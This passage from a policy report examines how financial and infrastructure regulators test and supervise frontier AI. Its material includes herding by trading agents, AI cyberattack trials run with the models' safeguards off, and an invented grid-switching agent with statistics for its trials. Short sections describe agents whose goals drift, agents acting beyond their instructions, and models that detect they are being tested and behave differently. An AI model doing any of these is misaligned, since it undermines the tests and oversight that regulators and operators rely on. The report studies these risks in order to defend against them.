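The Bank of England rejected the criticism in a letter dated 1 April, which the committee published two weeks later. Breeden wrote that the Bank was already analysing how AI might change the financial system and running simulations, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

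The regulators' best argument is that their resilience rules apply whatever the cause of a disruption. A payment system has to recover within its impact tolerance whether a disk fails or a criminal attacks it, with or without an AI model. Bailey told the committee in July that the Bank's approach already assumed that disruption would happen. Frontier AI made the scenarios that firms had to plan for more severe but did not change the firms' basic duty.

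Attacks in the autumn partly supported his view. In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not of a new kind, and the NCSC thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

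Bailey had also cautioned against overestimating the models, writing that success in simulations did not prove they could reliably attack well-defended companies, that heavy use could be expensive, and that developers restricted access to the most powerful versions. This evidence was soon out of date. On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A real clearing house should be harder to attack, but it can no longer count on the cost to deter criminals.

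The regulators' argument is weaker for firms' own AI. Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules* reported that Breeden told the ECB's forum in Sintra in June that "our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". Recovery rules deal with a service that stops, so they help less when an agent keeps working but pursues the wrong goal, or when many agents make decisions that are reasonable individually but harmful together.

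By July the Bank was also less certain that its existing standards were enough to deal with attackers. Its Financial Policy Committee had concluded that advances in frontier AI had increased the risks to financial stability (Bank of England, 2026). Bailey wrote that the Bank was considering whether firms could currently recover well enough, and that it would consult on managing cyber risk. The Treasury Committee was therefore too harsh if it meant that the Bank was doing nothing, but it was right that the existing rules might need to change, and by the summer the Bank largely agreed.

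### What the Bank of England is testing

Some parts of the Bank's work are much closer to a real test than others. The broadest is an analysis of how AI investment and adoption might affect the economy and financial markets. Breeden told the committee that this analysis would help the Bank include a wide range of outcomes in its stress tests, according to PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*.

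The Bank is also studying "herding", in which many AI agents trade in the same direction at once. Suppose ten funds use agents to trade the same share, and each fund's sale lowers the price by half a percentage point. If the first agent sells after a fall of 2%, the second after 4%, the third after 6% and so on, a 2% fall leads to one sale and the price ends up 2.5% down. If all ten use the same model and sell after a fall of 2%, the price ends up 7% down.

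In the second case, no agent has malfunctioned, and a supervisor who tested any one of them might find nothing wrong. The clearing house would still have to call for more margin as the price fell. Computer Weekly reported that the Bank is working with Germany's central bank and an innovation centre at the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design make herding more likely. Breeden was especially concerned about agents whose objectives drift away from the ones they were given.

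These results come from simulations, so how well they apply to real markets depends on how closely the simulated agents resemble those that firms use. Supervisors could still use them to decide what to ask about, such as how many traders rely on one model and whether someone can stop its agents when prices are falling.

In CBEST, a Bank of England scheme for testing cyber resilience, specialists imitate real attackers' methods against a firm's live systems and staff. According to UK Finance, the Bank is considering adding AI scenarios, in which firms would have less time to respond, to CBEST and a similar scheme called STAR-FS. Bailey also expected the Bank's system-wide cyber stress tests to give more weight to attacks that disrupt many firms at once or spread through shared suppliers.

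That change could expose conflicts between companies' recovery plans that testing one company at a time misses. Bailey gave similar advice internationally as chair of the FSB. In August he called frontier AI's cyber risk the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system and asked firms and technology suppliers to prepare for simultaneous disruption (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'*).

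In July the Bank was also considering whether to require stronger forms of recovery for some critical services. One is a "bare metal rebuild", in which staff reconstruct a system on empty machines, isolated from anything an attacker might have reached. Another is a stand-in facility that provides a minimum service until the main system is restored. Both would be expensive, but either could help after an attack by an AI model or a mistake by a firm's own AI agent, as long as the attacker or agent could not also reach the backup.

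### Supervisors' own skills

Supervisors need to understand frontier AI well enough to judge these tests and the plans firms send them. The ESRB listed authorities' capability as one of four areas where frontier AI was putting pressure on resilience, because authorities have to keep their expectations and stress tests in line with what the models can do. Breeden said central banks should think as hard about using AI in their own work as about supervising its use by others.

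The Bank of England gets much of its technical knowledge from elsewhere in government. Bailey told MPs that it could draw on the AI Security Institute's expertise and the NCSC's intelligence. This is sensible, since few financial regulators could build a laboratory to test frontier models. But Bailey did not say how many of the Bank's supervisors could judge whether a clearing house had tested an AI agent properly. They could not judge this from the institute's results for a model.

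EU supervisors have a further difficulty because the leading developers are outside the EU. The ESRB wanted the EU and its member states to have adequate access to new models. Without that access, a supervisor might have to judge a bank's defences against a model that neither the supervisor nor the bank had used.

A supervisor can also rely on the skills of the firms it oversees, but APRA's review found that many internal audit and risk teams lacked the specialist skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents and AI-written code. A supervisor may therefore receive a favourable audit report from a team that could not have detected a problem.

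### Enforcement up to December 2026

APRA warned in its April letter that it would take stronger action, and enforcement where appropriate, against companies that did not control AI risks properly. None of the 2026 letters and statements described here reports a penalty for a failure to control frontier AI.

Financial regulators have punished false claims about AI. In March 2024 the SEC announced that two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a total of $400,000 for misleading the public about their use of AI. Like the case against ASX, these cases concerned misleading statements, not unsafe systems.

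It is too early to conclude that supervisors are unwilling to penalise unsafe uses of AI. TSB and ASX each paid their penalties more than four years after the events, so a fine for an event in 2026 might not come until about 2030. If a firm's AI agent caused serious damage, the firm could also argue that it had acted reasonably because it had followed all 12 of the FSB's practices.

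## Applying the same controls to AI in electricity, water and health systems

When frontier AI arrived in 2026, financial supervisors could respond with powers they already had. Regulators of power grids, water supplies and hospitals have different powers. Most can fine an operator for poor security, but few have to approve new software before the operator uses it.

### Who can approve, inspect, set limits and fine

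In the EU, the NIS2 Directive of 2022 sets cybersecurity duties for energy, water and health, among other sectors. The UK's Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 cover the same three sectors. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, writes reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. These standards bind US companies once the federal energy regulator approves them. US water utilities and hospitals have no comparable set of binding reliability standards.

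For large operators, the main powers are:

| Operator | Approval before a technology change | Independent expert | Limit on outages | Fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU grid company or water utility | No general requirement | Authority can order an outside security audit | National standards, which vary | For poor security, a maximum of at least €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| EU hospital | Outside certifiers approve many medical devices, but not other software | Authority can order an outside security audit | No EU limit | Same as for EU utilities |
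| British electricity network or English water company | No general requirement | Authority can make it appoint an approved inspector | Compensation for long supply cuts, often after 12 hours | Up to £17 million for poor security; up to 10% of turnover for breaching a licence |
| English NHS hospital | Outside certifiers approve many medical devices; the hospital approves other clinical software | Authority can make it appoint an approved inspector | No national limit | Up to £17 million for poor security |
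| US grid company | The company authorises its own changes, and must test those to its most important control systems | Regional bodies audit compliance | Backup control centre must take over within two hours | More than $1 million per violation per day |
| US water utility | States approve changes to treatment plants, but not software in general | No federal requirement | No federal limit | Civil penalties under drinking water law |
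| US hospital | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises many medical devices, but not other software | No general requirement | No federal limit, but the hospital needs a contingency plan | Penalties for failing to protect health data |

NERC's standards come closest to the resilience rules in finance. A grid company must be able to run the grid from a backup within two hours of losing its main control centre. Clearing houses have the same two-hour aim, but NERC also requires an annual test in which the backup runs for at least two hours. Another standard gives a company at most 30 minutes to bring the grid back within certain critical limits, because a second failure during that time could black out a whole region.

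NERC also requires the people who run the high-voltage grid in real time to hold a certificate. It wrote that standard for human operators, so it is unclear how the standard would apply if software gave the instructions. The rules on technology changes require a company to record the software versions on its important control systems, but if the company uses a model that runs on the developer's computers, a new version of the model may not change that record.

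An NHS hospital has something similar to a go-live decision. Before it uses new clinical software, a senior clinician trained in software safety has to approve a written safety case. But the clinician works for the hospital, and no regulator has to agree.

### Safety components under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates some AI in infrastructure directly. It treats a system as high-risk if it is intended as a "safety component" in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is one that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. The Act cites systems that monitor water pressure as an example and excludes tools used only for cybersecurity. Hospitals are not on this list, but the Act separately treats systems that rank emergency patients by urgency as high-risk.

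The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to manage the systems' risks, document how they work, keep logs and make sure that people can oversee and stop them. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed them six days before that date, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to infrastructure and other stand-alone systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) says the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards for providers.

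Even then, the Act lets providers of infrastructure systems assess their own compliance, so no outsider has to check a system before launch. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the amendments clarified the Act's grace period for systems already on the market before the start date. Such a system is generally exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly. A utility that installed an AI system in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for some time, and might later have to argue about whether a new model was a significant change.

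### Advice from the cyber agencies

More specific advice exists, but it is voluntary. In December 2025 nine agencies from seven countries, led by the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies, issued guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as valves and circuit breakers. The guidance, CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), states that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The US water industry's security network sent it to its members the next day (WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance* (2025)).

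The agencies' main recommendations were:

- Test the AI on separate equipment first, then on realistic systems that are not in use, and only then on live ones.
- Send data out of the control network to the AI, so that the AI has no permanent way in.
- Keep a person involved in active control, because a problem can grow before the staff notice it.
- Set performance and safety thresholds for returning to systems without AI.
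- Have suppliers disclose any sign that their AI can give bad advice, and let the operator switch AI features off.

CISA and its partners acknowledged that current technical standards for AI mostly concern office systems. They also said it was unclear whether tools for explaining a model's decisions would be good enough for industrial use. An operator could therefore follow all their advice and still have no recognised standard to test its AI against.

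### Britain's unfinished cyber law

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would strengthen the 2018 regulations. It would extend them to data centres, companies that manage other firms' technology, and suppliers that regulators designate as critical, according to Travers Smith's *The UK’s new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. It would also cover companies that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of electricity demand.

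Under the bill, regulated organisations would have to report a significant incident within 24 hours and give more detail within 72, even if the incident had not yet disrupted the service (Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026)). The House of Lords is due to consider the bill again on 7 December. ComplianceHub does not expect the bill to have much practical effect until about 2028, because many of its duties depend on further regulations.

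The government addressed AI late in the bill's progress. In October, the UK's AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the country had to prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents "act beyond their instructions" (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He promised a specialist team to respond to them. A week later the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

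The new power could be much wider than that description suggests. Smith (2026) argued in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Its practical reach will depend on the regulations that follow and on whether foreign companies cooperate.

In August, the government also suggested it might ban essential services from buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, 2026, *UK gov floats new essential services measures*). A ban would let the government block a supplier in advance, but not a particular change to a system.

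A House of Lords committee said in November that the bill fell short of the security standards the country needed. It also wanted regulators to have enough resources to enforce the rules (Martin, 2026, *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*). Pinsent Masons reported that MPs had earlier questioned whether regulators had the technical expertise. Some members of the Lords wanted a lead regulator for cybersecurity, but a single body might be overloaded with reports and know less about each industry. Ofgem, the energy regulator, has at least given one director responsibility for both cyber regulation and AI (Westminster Brief, *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*).

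### An invented example: an agent that switches power lines

Suppose a company that runs a regional high-voltage grid wants to use an AI agent for switching, which means opening and closing circuit breakers to reroute electricity. The agent would at first propose actions to the control room and later carry out some of them itself. The example and all its figures are invented.

Whether a switching action is safe depends on the rest of the grid. Suppose a city needs 1,200 megawatts in the evening and gets it through three identical lines, each able to carry up to 700. If the control room switches one off for repair, the other two carry 600 each, within their limits. But a grid must also be able to withstand the sudden loss of another line, and the last line could not carry 1,200. At night, when the city needs only 600 megawatts, the same repair is safe because one line could carry the full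 load.

The company first names the service it must protect, which is the city's electricity supply, not the agent. Its board then sets an impact tolerance of no more than 50,000 customers without power for an hour and no line above its limit for more than 15 minutes.

That tolerance does not cover every danger, because the agent could kill someone within a second if it turns on a line that a crew is repairing. A clearing house can usually correct a wrong record later, so financial resilience rules can focus on how quickly a service recovers. The grid company also has to prevent some errors, for example with a physical lock that keeps a line disconnected while people are working on it.

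Next, the company maps what the agent depends on: sensor readings, a computer model of the grid, the repair schedule, the AI developer, a cloud company and the connection to the breakers. The company finds that the agent and the control-room screens use the same sensor readings. If a faulty sensor shows a busy line as idle, the agent may propose a dangerous action, and the person checking the proposal will see nothing wrong. The company therefore checks important proposals against a separate set of sensors.

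The fallback is for people to do the switching themselves. Before the company introduced the agent, five operators could each prepare four actions an hour, or 20 in total, and a bad storm required 18. If the company cut the team to two, they could prepare only eight. If the agent then failed during a bad storm, the backlog would grow by ten actions an hour.

CISA and its partners warned that staff who rely heavily on AI may also lose the skills to work without it. The company could keep enough operators on call and run one shift a week without the agent. Both measures would use up part of the savings that made the agent attractive.

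### Why 3,000 clean trials

The company now runs the agent in a trial alongside its human operators. The agent reads live data and proposes actions, but the operators make their decisions without seeing the proposals. Engineers later test each proposal in a simulation of the grid as it was when the agent made it. They count a failure whenever the proposal would have broken a safety rule or overloaded a line. Comparing the proposals with the operators' decisions would not be enough, because two different actions can both be safe.

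Suppose the agent has the same chance *p* of failing in each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials with no failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, the engineers look for the value of *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

An upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the agent's failure rate therefore requires about 3,000 trials without a failure, because a run that long would be unlikely if the true rate were 1 in 1,000 or higher. The true rate may be lower.

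With 20 switching actions a day, the trial takes 150 days. It takes longer if the agent fails:

| Failures in the trial | Trials needed for a bound of 1 in 1,000 | Days at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3,000 | 150 |
| 1 | about 4,750 | 240 |
| 2 | about 6,300 | 315 |

The control room carries out 7,300 actions a year, so with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 the agent could still make about seven unsafe proposals a year. If the operators caught nine out of ten of them, fewer than one a year would reach the grid.

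Without the operators, the company would need a much better agent. Keeping unsafe actions to at most one in ten years would require a failure rate below 1 in 73,000. Showing that would take about 219,000 trials without a failure, or 30 years of switching. A live trial can justify using the agent as an adviser, but it can't show that the agent is safe enough to act alone.

### When the trials count for less

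The calculation assumes that each trial gives new information. If the 3,000 proposals came from only 100 different situations, and the agent always did the same thing in each, the company would effectively have 100 trials, and the bound would be 3% rather than 0.1%.

The problem is worse in a water utility. An agent that sets the chlorine dose every 15 minutes would make 3,000 decisions in about a month, but conditions barely change from one decision to the next. A hospital testing an agent that ranks emergency patients would have more varied cases. But it might not learn for weeks whether the agent had ranked a patient wrongly, and it might never find out if the patient went home.

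Trials also have to resemble the conditions in which the company will use the agent. A trial from April to August would include no winter storms. Even if a trial did include storms and they produced 2% of the proposals, the company would have only 60 storm cases, and 60 cases without a failure give an upper bound of 5% on the failure rate. The company can simulate thousands more storms, but the value of the results depends on how accurate the simulation is.

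A new model version weakens the evidence further, because the company tested the old version and the formula gives no reason to assume that the new one has the same failure rate. If a new version arrives every six months and each needs a 150-day trial, the company can use each version for about a month before the next one arrives.

Replaying the 3,000 recorded cases would take far less time, and it is good evidence if the cases still represent the grid and nobody has used them to improve the agent. But staff will be tempted to adjust the agent's instructions and try again until it passes. If ten versions each have a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and make unrelated errors, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass a 3,000-case test. The company therefore needs new cases for the final test and must record every attempt.

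### Expert review, go-live and reporting

An independent expert should examine the test results and choose some test cases that neither the company nor the AI developer has seen. ASX's licence conditions required its expert mainly to assess whether ASX had planned suitable checks. An expert reviewing the grid company would do better to assess whether it has demonstrated its claimed failure rate in the conditions where it will use the agent. In Britain, the authority might be able to require such a review through its power to order an inspection by an approved person. In the United States, the company would probably have to volunteer for one.

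The company makes separate decisions about letting the agent advise and letting it act. It writes the conditions before the trial begins:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for starting |
|---|---|---|
| Trial | Make proposals that the control room doesn't see | Successful tests on separate equipment |
| Advice | Make proposals that operators approve or reject | 3,000 clean trials and a favourable expert report |
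| Limited action | Carry out listed routine actions that separate safety software has checked | A full year of advice, new tests in simulated storms and a second expert report |

One unsafe action that reached the grid would send the agent back to the advice stage. In the limited stage, it could not act near repair crews or when the grid was under strain.

Recent guidance on AI agents supports starting with separate, low-risk tasks, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*. The limited stage is harder to reconcile with the CISA guidance on safety decisions. The three-line example shows how a routine action can become a safety decision when demand rises, which would weaken any argument by the company that routine switching is not one.

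The advice stage depends on operators being willing to reject proposals. After months of good advice, they may approve almost everything. The company could measure this by adding unsafe proposals to training exercises. If the operators caught 40 out of 50, one in five unsafe proposals might get through. The real figure could be higher, because people tend to be more alert in an exercise.

Existing laws would give the regulator little information about the agent's errors. NERC's rules on reporting cyber incidents concern attacks, so they may not cover an agent that made a mistake by itself. From December 2027 the EU's AI Act will require a report within two days if a high-risk system causes serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, but near misses fall well below that threshold.

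In February 2026, the British opposition MP Ben Spencer tried to fill this gap by proposing that incident reports identify new kinds of failure in machine-learning systems, including those whose effects someone had prevented (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*, 2026). The invented company could make a similar agreement with its regulator and report each month how many proposals the agent made, how many the operators rejected, how many the safety software blocked, and whether the model had changed.

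### Where AI differs from ordinary software

Engineers can usually specify what ordinary software should do for a given input and test whether it does, but they cannot write a complete specification for an agent that interprets instructions and handles situations nobody listed. The best remedy is to surround the agent with ordinary software that allows only certain actions, much like Nasdaq's limits on its trading model. On a grid, however, two actions can each be safe alone but dangerous together, so the safety software has to recalculate the state of the grid before each action, and it may rely on the same faulty sensors as the agent. Very strict limits will also make the agent least useful in a storm, when the control room most needs help.

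New versions of AI models can arrive within months, and their effects are harder to list than those of the changed setting behind the Tokyo outage. An operator can ask the developer to keep the old version available, or run a model on its own computers. The evidence from its trials then still applies, but the model will also retain any weakness that attackers have since discovered, and the developer may eventually stop supporting it.

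Under US medical-device law, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan describes the permitted changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what results they must achieve. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. This works well for a company that trains its own narrow model to read scans. A company that rents a general-purpose model cannot describe the next version in advance, but it could still commit to a fixed set of tests.

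A system may also behave differently during a test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of using software that detected emissions tests and reduced a car's pollution only while they were running. An AI model may detect signs of a test without anyone programming it to do so. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model sometimes generated comments during safety tests that it seemed to be in one.

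The grid company's trial uses live data, which makes it harder for the agent to recognise as a test. But if the agent proposes opening a breaker and the next reading shows it still closed, the agent has a clue that it is being tested. The company should therefore keep using the simulation to check the agent's actions after launch. If the failure rate rose to 1%, checking one action a day would take 100 days on average to find a failure, while checking all 20 of the day's actions would take five days. These checks find an unsafe action only after it has happened, so they can limit further damage but not prevent the first failure.

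Finally, one model can fail in many places at once, which can also happen with ordinary software. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals and airlines. An AI model could cause a similar problem without an update if many operators' agents made the same mistake in the same unusual conditions.

Suppose four neighbouring grid companies share enough reserve power to replace 1,500 megawatts, and a mistake by any one company's AI agent would cut off 500 megawatts of supply. The reserve can cover three such mistakes. If all four companies use the same model and a heatwave leads every agent to make the mistake on the same afternoon, they lose 2,000 megawatts and have to disconnect customers.

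Regulators could ask neighbouring companies to use different models, install new versions at different times, or keep some control rooms free of AI. Different models may still share errors, because developers use similar training data and methods. Installing a new version in stages also leaves some companies exposed to known faults for longer, and a small water utility may have only one affordable supplier. Before choosing these measures, a regulator would need a register showing which model and version each operator uses, including models built into software from other companies.
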